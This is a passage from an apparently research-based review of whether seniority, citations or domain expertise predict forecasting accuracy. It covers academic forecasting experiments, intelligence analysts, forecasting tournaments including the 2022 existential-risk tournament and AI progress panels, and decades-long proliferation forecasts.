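A person's accuracy on one forecast was a better guide to their accuracy on others. Among the academics, an error 100 points smaller on the four-cent treatment was associated with errors about 10 points smaller on the other treatments, and the link was two to three times as strong among students and online workers. Performance weighting relies on this persistence. Averaging the forecasts helped even more. The mean of all the academics' forecasts had an error of 93 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individuals, because people's errors went in different directions and partly cancelled.

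### Levels and rankings

Whether the academics beat the non-experts depends on how one scores the forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope gave the same survey to several groups of students and to online workers. They scored everyone by average error and by rank correlation, which is 1 if a forecaster puts the treatments in exactly the right order and averages 0 for random guessing.

| Group | People | Average error (points) | Average rank correlation | Rank correlation of the group's mean forecast |
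|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 208 | 169 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 147 | 168 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The academics' forecasts have a clearly lower average error than the online workers', but their rank correlation is no higher. The online workers' mean forecast has the highest rank correlation in the table.

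Both scores can be right, because a person can know which of two things is larger without knowing how large either is. Suppose three treatments produce 1,600, 1,900 and 2,100 points. A forecaster who predicts 1,400, 1,700 and 1,900 ranks them correctly but has an average error of 200. Another who predicts 1,750, 1,950 and 1,900 reverses the top two but has an average error of only 133.

Most of the non-experts' errors were of the first kind. A quarter of the online workers gave forecasts that were, on average, at least 200 points too low, but hardly any academics did. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that the starting position of the survey's sliders may have contributed by pulling careless answers down. If so, the experts did better partly because the sliders affected their answers less.

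Decisions about risk can depend on either rankings or levels. A health ministry with fifteen suspect chemicals and money to test three needs a ranking. To decide whether any of them is dangerous enough to ban, it needs to know the level of risk, and confusing a 0.1% risk with a 10% risk would be a serious mistake even if the ranking were perfect. Academics as a group beat the lay groups on levels, which gives some support to asking domain experts before lay people. The results don't support asking the most senior expert, because neither rank nor citations predicted accuracy on levels or rankings. Range restriction could explain why seniority didn't predict academics' accuracy on levels, but it is an unlikely explanation for rankings, where academics did not beat the lay groups.

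One key-pressing experiment is limited evidence about expert forecasting. DellaVigna and Pope point out that experts might have a larger advantage on questions that involve institutional detail, such as health insurance, or that have more earlier studies to draw on. Their forecasters also spent only about twenty minutes on the survey, while an expert advising a government might take weeks.

### Tests across many studies

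*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), the most recent large test, analysed 53,298 forecasts of research findings. The forecasts covered all 100 projects that researchers had posted on a public prediction website between 2020 and 2024, and results were available for 66 of them. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the relevant field did not increase accuracy. Some people did well in study after study, so forecasting skill was fairly stable. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, so a listener could not use confidence to identify the skilled ones.

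In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion, finding that scientists were more accurate when they had expertise in the domain they were predicting. They were also more accurate when they used simpler models and based their predictions on earlier data. The two studies may disagree because knowing a social trend's history helps in forecasting it, while a new experiment has no history to draw on. Both studies compare specialists with non-specialists, though, and junior researchers can be specialists, so these comparisons don't show whether seniority predicts accuracy.

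Age is only a rough guide to experience, since someone of 60 may have been in the field for just five years. In *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), people forecast how well various interventions would persuade American Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. In an exploratory analysis, academics had a squared error 0.089 lower than other forecasters, and practitioners had one 0.081 lower, but age made essentially no difference. Even a thirty-year age gap would raise or lower the expected squared error by less than 0.03 (own calculation from the published standard error), about a third of the academics' advantage.

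*Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* compares 209 expert forecasts about biathletes with a simple rule that assumes continuity with the past. The experts were right 52.2% of the time and the rule 58.4%. Coaches and sport leaders made 42 of the forecasts and were right 52.4% of the time, while the rule was right 73.8% of the time on the same cases. Those 42 forecasts cover only 15 athlete-seasons, too few to show that sport leaders are generally worse than the rule, but they show no sign that holding a senior post improves accuracy.

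### Senior intelligence analysts

The clearest result in favour of experience comes from professional forecasters. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts had given their forecasts numerical probabilities, so "very unlikely", for example, meant one chance in ten. Two experts from outside the unit determined which events had happened.

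The forecasts were very good overall, with 94% of them on the correct side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes compared senior and junior analysts on discrimination, measured as how often they gave a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). This means that senior analysts put roughly 5% of such pairs in the wrong order, compared with roughly 9% for junior analysts. On calibration, both groups tended to be underconfident, and experience did not reduce this.

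In this study, "senior" generally meant more than four years in the unit, with occasional adjustments for experience elsewhere. The comparison is therefore about the first few years of a job, when people in many occupations improve quickly, and has little bearing on whether someone with thirty years' experience is better than someone with ten.

The *p*-value also makes the result look more robust than it is. The significance test treats the forecasts as independent, but they came from only 15 people, seven of whom counted as senior for some or all of the period. One or two gifted analysts could have produced much of the difference. Allowing for this would widen the margin of error, and an increase of about 14% would make the difference non-significant (own calculation). The test also does not adjust for difficulty. Discrimination was 0.966 on easier forecasts and 0.913 on harder ones, a gap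 slightly larger than the one between senior and junior analysts, so either group could have benefited from having easier assignments. Managers reviewed everybody's forecasts before release, which probably made juniors and seniors look more alike than they were.

An article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, takes the difference as a sign that analytical experience improves accuracy. Another possible explanation is that weak forecasters leave within four years. The distinction hardly matters to a policymaker deciding whose report to trust, because the senior analyst is likely to be more accurate either way. It matters more when applying the result to scientists, because their employers do not promote or dismiss them for their forecasts.

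Mandel and Barnes contrast their result with Tetlock's study of political experts, in which experience had no effect. They suggest that accountability explains why the analysts' forecasts were so much better overall. The analysts had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials, while Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their answers anonymously. The analysts also made such forecasts constantly and could see what happened over the following months, which is closer to the conditions in which Kahneman and Klein expect experience to produce skill. But the feedback was informal, because intelligence organisations seldom measure the accuracy of their forecasts.

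### Highly cited cancer researchers

Citation counts did correlate with accuracy in one study. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees about mouse tumour experiments that a replication project was about to repeat. Participants estimated the probability that the repeat would produce a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large.

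On average, the experts gave the replications a 75% chance of meeting the significance criterion and a 50% chance of meeting the effect-size criterion. All five replications with known results failed both. The experts' mean Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

Benjamin and colleagues measured standing by the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Researchers with a higher h-index gave lower probabilities and so had better scores. The correlation between h-index and forecast was −0.18 for significance and −0.15 for effect size. On effect size, experts with a high h-index had a mean Brier score of 0.17, clearly better than they would have scored by always answering 50%.

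Familiarity with the specific topic, by contrast, was associated with lower accuracy. When researchers had cited the original study or published similar work, their mean Brier score on significance was 0.61, against 0.52 for other forecasts (lower is better), although the interval for the difference just includes zero. They were also more optimistic about these studies, giving a probability of 75% or more in 63% of forecasts, compared with 51% of the others. Commitment to a line of research may make people trust its results too much, but people also tend to cite papers they already find convincing, so the optimism may have come before the commitment.

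All five replications failed, so these comparisons can't show whether a researcher can tell a sound study from a weak one. If one researcher answers 40% to every question and another answers 60%, neither has shown that ability, but their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.36 when every replication fails. The scores would be reversed if every replication succeeded. The highly cited researchers were more sceptical, which helped their scores here. They may have learned from experience how often results fail to replicate, or they may just be more pessimistic in general.

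Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test discrimination for this reason and call for a larger sample of experiments. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that the finished project repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers, so a larger sample is now available.

Only about 6% of the experts Benjamin and colleagues invited took part, and those who did had a lower average h-index than those who didn't (25.6 against 32.4). The most eminent researchers may have been the least willing to have their forecasts scored. In the part of the survey that trainees also took, the experts did somewhat better than the trainees on significance (a mean Brier score of 0.43 against 0.51) and equally well on effect size.

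### From short questions to long-run risk

These tests count most heavily against the idea that a successful career selects for good judgement in general. Full professors have passed more rounds of selection than assistant professors, and the key-pressing experiment was unfamiliar to nearly everyone, so better general judgement should have shown up there. The workshop results are compatible with a small advantage, but neither study is compatible with the large one people tend to assume when they ask for the most eminent person available.

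Long-run risks differ from these questions in several ways, including how rare the events are. In the intelligence study, the forecast events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time (own calculation from the published variance of the outcomes), so skill at forecasting them may not extend to rare disasters. The workshop questions had numerical answers that somebody had already measured, so answering them was more like taking an exam than making a forecast.

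To answer risk questions, experts must also apply what they know to conditions that nobody has observed. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) tested a mild version of this by asking experts how far experimental results would hold up with different participants, tasks and measures of output. The experts expected the results to vary more across demographic groups than they did, and their forecasts were "not that informative". Simply predicting no change worked very well. If researchers struggle to predict how a finding will transfer from one online task to another, we should not expect them to predict with much precision how a technology will behave in a society forty years from now. However, none of these tests included questions that an expert could answer by calculation.

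Another difference is that the researchers running a test supply the questions. In practice a senior scientist may be most useful for noticing a hazard that nobody else has thought to ask about, and these studies did not measure that. The participants also had little at stake. They answered in private, mostly about other people's work, so the results provide almost no evidence about how founders judge the dangers of their own inventions. The cancer researchers came closest to judging their own work, and they were the most optimistic about the studies nearest to their own.

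The analysts' advantage is probably the hardest of these results to apply to long-run risk. They averaged about a hundred forecasts each on events that resolved within roughly a year, and nobody gets that kind of practice on fifty-year questions.

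## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask many people for probabilities on the same future events and score them once the outcomes are known. Tournaments have covered elections, wars, energy prices and AI, so they are closer to questions about risk than key-pressing experiments are. Few of them measured seniority, though. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts recorded years of experience and media prominence, and a pair of tournaments on societal change recorded whether people had published on the topic. The others mostly compare domain experts with superforecasters or the public, so their results can help someone decide whether to consult an expert, but not how to choose among experts.

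### Experience and fame among political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for almost twenty years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of predictions at about 29,000, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The larger figure probably counts the probability of each outcome separately, since a typical question had three possible outcomes.

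One such question, according to the online summary *Expert Political judgment*, might be whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes. Most questions closed within five years, but a few ran for 25, so nobody could score them until 2022.

The experts barely beat a forecaster who gives every outcome one chance in three. They did better than the Berkeley undergraduates whom Tetlock used for comparison, but were usually less accurate than rules that simply extrapolated from the past. Experts with more years in the field were no more accurate than the others, and specialists had almost no advantage over experts from other fields. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the common summary that experts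 forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and say that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

The finding about specialists is limited because the outsiders were themselves experts and knew far more about politics than the undergraduates did. So some knowledge of politics seems to have helped, while further specialisation added little. The finding about experience is also limited, because the experts averaged 12 years in their fields and there may have been too few beginners to reveal any rapid improvement early in a career.

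The experts with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than their less prominent colleagues, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock blames the media's preference for confidence. He says that before the 2016 US presidential election, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Clinton lost, so the first group's Brier score was 0.49 and the second's was at least 0.90, where lower is better (own calculation).

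If journalists prefer confident guests, famous pundits will tend to be overconfident even if appearing on television doesn't harm their judgement. Either way, listeners have reason to be wary of them. But Tetlock's result may not apply to scientists who became famous by winning a prize from other scientists.

Style of thinking distinguished good forecasters from bad ones better than any credential did. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's labels of hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When an outcome surprised them, they revised their probabilities by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If the evidence justified lowering a probability from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 56% and a typical hedgehog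 at about 72% (own calculation).

Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialties. This casts some doubt on pioneers' forecasts of a technology's long-term effects, which governments ask them for, because a researcher who has built a career on one powerful idea may well be a hedgehog. But some pioneers are foxes, and Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics, where one big idea seldom explains much. The experts also had little reason to try hard, since they answered anonymously and the study had no public winners or losers.

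### Social scientists on societal change

Specialists had an advantage in the tournaments that Grossmann and colleagues ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers asked teams of academics to make monthly forecasts over a year for 12 social measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and bias against Asian Americans. Each team received three years of past data on its topics.

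In the first tournament, forecasts from 86 teams were less accurate on average than a set of simple statistical rules on nine of the 12 topics, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*. They were also no better than forecasts from more than 800 members of the public who saw the same data. Six months later, 120 teams with newer data still did worse than the rules on eight topics.

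Among these generally weak forecasters, those who had published on the topic were more accurate, but those who were more confident in their own expertise were not. A publication record is closer to a measure of seniority than the label "expert" is, though a celebrated economist may have published nothing on polarisation. Multidisciplinary teams also did better. About 80% of the participants had never made forecasts before, so many specialists may have known their subject well but lacked practice in turning that knowledge into numbers.

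The best teams in the first tournament did not usually do best in the second. Much of the ranking may therefore have been due to luck, and anyone who picked advisers by their scores in the first tournament would have gained little.

### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

Past scores were much more useful in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Five research programmes competed to give the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions, such as whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash in the East China Sea. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning programme, the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made over two years, about 200 each. Most of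 the experts in other studies made far fewer.

Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Some of the experts it consulted expected this to fail. The superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if their success had been mostly luck. In the second year, the averaged forecasts of five teams of 12 superforecasters beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

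Being called "super" and working with other good forecasters may have contributed to the superforecasters' accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the same people would have done without the label. The project also trained forecasters to avoid common biases, which improved accuracy by about 10%. Intelligence and time spent deliberating also correlated with accuracy, but neither was the dominant factor, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

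Superforecasters were selected for their forecasting scores, regardless of academic rank, so a retired engineer and a professor of international relations could both qualify. They are a useful comparison group for experts because they have shown skill at forecasting without necessarily knowing much about the subject.

### Did superforecasters beat the experts?

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities (a pseudonym) and Yagudin (2022) review the evidence and conclude that it does not support the common belief that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%.

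The figure comes from a comparison between an internal prediction market for intelligence staff and the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. That method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The researchers who made the comparison tried about twenty methods and picked the best one afterwards, although several others scored nearly as well.

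When the project's forecasters and the analysts both used a prediction market, they did about equally well. A plain average of the forecasters' predictions was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Much of the forecasters' well-known 30% advantage therefore came from a better way of combining forecasts, and it is little evidence of who had better judgement. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their expertise. One commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been predicting the price of the rouble.

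technicalities and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with skilled generalists directly. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly, and an unpublished extension gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. The reviewers thought that expertise might matter more in a technical field such as machine learning, but put only 40% on this. A tournament that began three months after they published gave a partial test.

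### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, slightly more than half of them superforecasters, answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and related subjects. Two analysts reviewed applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements. This process separated experts from non-experts but did not rank the experts by seniority.

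Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams, and in the last stage each merged team saw what the others had written. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. The institute paid them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments, using reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030.

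The groups' forecasts of long-run risks differed widely. "Catastrophe" in the table means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute.

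| Median probability by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Measured in percentage points, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, as the institute says. But the experts' estimated probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (own calculation), so the split was not unique to AI.

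Learning more about a danger might make people worry more about it, but people who already worry about a danger are also more likely to study it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), and nobody knows whether those who stayed were typical. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war as well. Technical knowledge of AI cannot explain why someone is also more worried about nuclear weapons, but a general tendency to see the world as fragile could.

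Four months of argument hardly changed participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast could not embarrass them for decades. As evidence, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

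Reciprocal scoring rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts. In both groups, participants who scored higher gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, though there were only five of them. Superforecasters scored higher than experts overall, but Hadshar notes that this came from predicting one another's forecasts. They are a fairly small social circle and have discussed forecasts together for years, so their higher scores may only show that they know their friends' opinions.

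### Who was right about the first three years

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. At that gap, a random member of the most accurate group would outperform a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time (own calculation).

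Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individuals in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the difference between any two groups of participants.

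The groups tied overall but differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models (MATH for mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading long texts) and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
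| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. How much this should raise trust in the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the experts' probability for the whole set would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But language models improved at all these tasks together, for many of the same reasons. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the experts' probability would be only about 3 times as high (own calculation).

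Green technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have understood AI better, or they may have been more optimistic about technology in general, and their optimism happened to be justified for AI.

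### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run scores would show whose long-run estimates to trust. For example, if the people who were right about 2024 had mostly given AI a high chance of causing extinction, that would have been some reason to worry more. But they found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

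A listener therefore can't use the scores so far to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Forecasting skill and beliefs about risk may still be related, however.

Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as 0.15. With 169 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss it half the time. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, which the study would almost certainly detect (own calculation). A strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains plausible. For the 30 or so AI experts alone, the threshold is about 0.36, so even a strong relationship could easily be missed.

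Opposite effects may also have cancelled out. Forecasters who expected rapid technological change would have scored well on the AI questions and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture. Those who expected little change would have done the reverse, and would have gained slightly each time an unlikely disaster didn't happen. If the first group tends to fear AI and the second does not, overall accuracy could show no correlation with fear of AI even if accuracy on the AI questions did.

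Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that the forecasters most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, despite their enormous disagreement about extinction. Where their predictions for 2025 matched, the events of that year cannot show which group is more accurate. They disagree about what happens after AI becomes much more capable, for instance whether people could keep control of it, and no benchmark score from 2025 could settle that.

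The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, so one group will score better than the other on this question whichever way it resolves.

### Newer forecasts of AI

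Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It recruits prominent people, but its published summaries compare experts as a group with the superforecasters and the public, without separating senior experts from junior ones. Forecasts differ only slightly between the professions.

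Experts and superforecasters on this panel also mostly agree. Where they disagreed in late 2025, experts tended to expect more progress, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Early evidence suggests that even the experts expected too little. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards, about five years early, by solving five of 15 problems. With so few problems the percentage is rough, but solving one or two fewer would still have beaten the forecast for 2026.

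In spring 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. That exceeded the public's median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

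Superforecasters have been changing their minds about AI faster than experts have. The panel twice asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Among those who think AGI will arrive this century, the median forecast is now 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The superforecasters' move towards the experts' earlier position fits the view that experts saw the trend first, but it also fits Tetlock's description of good forecasters as people who revise their opinions readily.

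A much less senior group forecast AI progress in 2025 fairly well. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed forecasts by 421 people, most of whom found the survey through social media or a newsletter. About 58% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but no more than five years (own calculation).

| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
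|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

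Most of these medians are closer to the truth than the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI were, but the comparison is unfair to the earlier group. The 2025 forecasters were looking only one year ahead, and many of them already knew about a model that had raised several of the starting scores. The 2025 figures are also medians across hundreds of people. The survey had no senior group for comparison, so it does not show that junior researchers forecast better than senior ones.

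The forecasters predicted AI's test scores better than its effects in the world. The ranges they were 80% sure of contained the true result 87% of the time for software repairs, but only 58% of the time for revenue. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Of these questions, this one is the most relevant to risk, but it concerns a single event that depended on a company's judgement of its own products.

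Epoch AI also compared people who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). As in the 2022 tournament, near-term accuracy did not show whose longer-term view was better. However, about 90% of the forecasters expected such AI by 2040, so the survey could hardly test the accuracy of people who think it is a century away.

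## Forecasts checked ten or more years later

The few 25-year questions in Tetlock's study of political experts came from a side exercise. In 1988 and again in 1997, some participants gave probabilities for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues compare these answers with what happened. The exercise was small and hurried, and they admit it was never a priority. But the participants wrote down definite probabilities decades in advance, which is rare in studies of old predictions.

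### Nuclear weapons and state borders

The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of whom specialised in nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession (a person could be both). The rest were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

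Each group judged how likely 21 countries, such as Iran, Japan and Brazil, were to declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test explosion. Three did so by 2022: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions, nine of which happened.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rule assigns every case a probability equal to the actual frequency of change over that period, which nobody could have known in advance.

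| Period | Proliferation: specialists | Proliferation: generalists | Proliferation: base-rate rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists beat generalists on proliferation (effect size 0.40, *p* < 0.001) but had no significant advantage on borders (effect size 0.08, *p* = 0.41). The effect size is the average difference between the two groups' scores divided by the spread of that difference across questions.

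The significance test makes the proliferation result look firmer than it is because it treats each country in each period as a separate observation, 126 in all. These observations overlap, since a state that tests a bomb within five years has also tested one within 25. Comparing people avoids this problem. In the 1997 group, a randomly chosen proliferation specialist was more accurate than a randomly chosen generalist about 80% of the time, on a measure that keeps a few hard-to-forecast countries from dominating the average (own calculation from the published averages and spreads). This advantage is much larger than the one senior people had in the studies of academic rank or peer ratings.

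In forecasts covering 25 years, specialists gave the states that acquired nuclear weapons an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from generalists. They gave lower probabilities to the states that did not, 9% against 13%. When specialists put a state above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists overestimated proliferation less than generalists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger because a frightening subject makes its experts more important.

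Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the specialists gained most of their lead by ruling out very unlikely candidates such as Sweden. Looking only at hard cases, they found that the specialists still did better. This held when the hard cases were just the states that acquired nuclear weapons, when the researchers added Iran, and when they then added Iraq, Syria and Libya.

This may be because building a bomb depends on engineering that people understand well, while borders depend on politics that they understand much less. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that someone could reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts by asking a few questions, such as whether a state has an active weapons programme and whether it feels mortally threatened. This fits the argument that knowing the mechanism helps most where physics or chemistry limits what can happen.

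Early access to news explains the result less well, because that kind of lead should fade over longer horizons, and the specialists' lead did not. On average, specialists gave states that went nuclear a probability 55 percentage points higher than other states over five years, and 63 points higher over 25 years. For generalists, the gaps were 33 and 39 points (own calculation).

Accuracy declined with time on both topics, but Tetlock and colleagues report that it fell faster on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the short run. Error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation. Some increase is unavoidable, since more things change in 25 years than in five. But the base-rate rule's error rose by 0.08 on both topics, so the difference is not simply due to borders becoming harder to forecast at a faster rate than proliferation (own calculation). Still, this compares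 only two topics, and the five-year proliferation score for the 1997 group depends on a single new nuclear power, Pakistan. Many more topics would be needed to show that an early advantage generally predicts a lasting one.

None of this tests seniority, because the forecasters classified themselves by their work on the topic. In 1988 they said whether a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons or proliferation. In 1997 they used a five-point scale, with instructions to choose the top two points only if they had written articles or other analyses on the topic. A doctoral student with two articles and a professor with fifty could both have counted as specialists. Tetlock and colleagues report no comparison by rank, years of experience or citations. Their result is a good reason to ask a proliferation specialist about proliferation, but it doesn't help in choosing between specialists.

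### How the study handled rare events

Tetlock and colleagues chose topics on which change occurred in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They left out countries such as Iceland, because a forecaster can look very accurate by predicting that Iceland will not build a nuclear bomb. They also compared everyone with a rule that always predicts no change. The specialists beat that rule on proliferation over 25 years, with a Brier score of 0.05 against 0.12 (lower is better).

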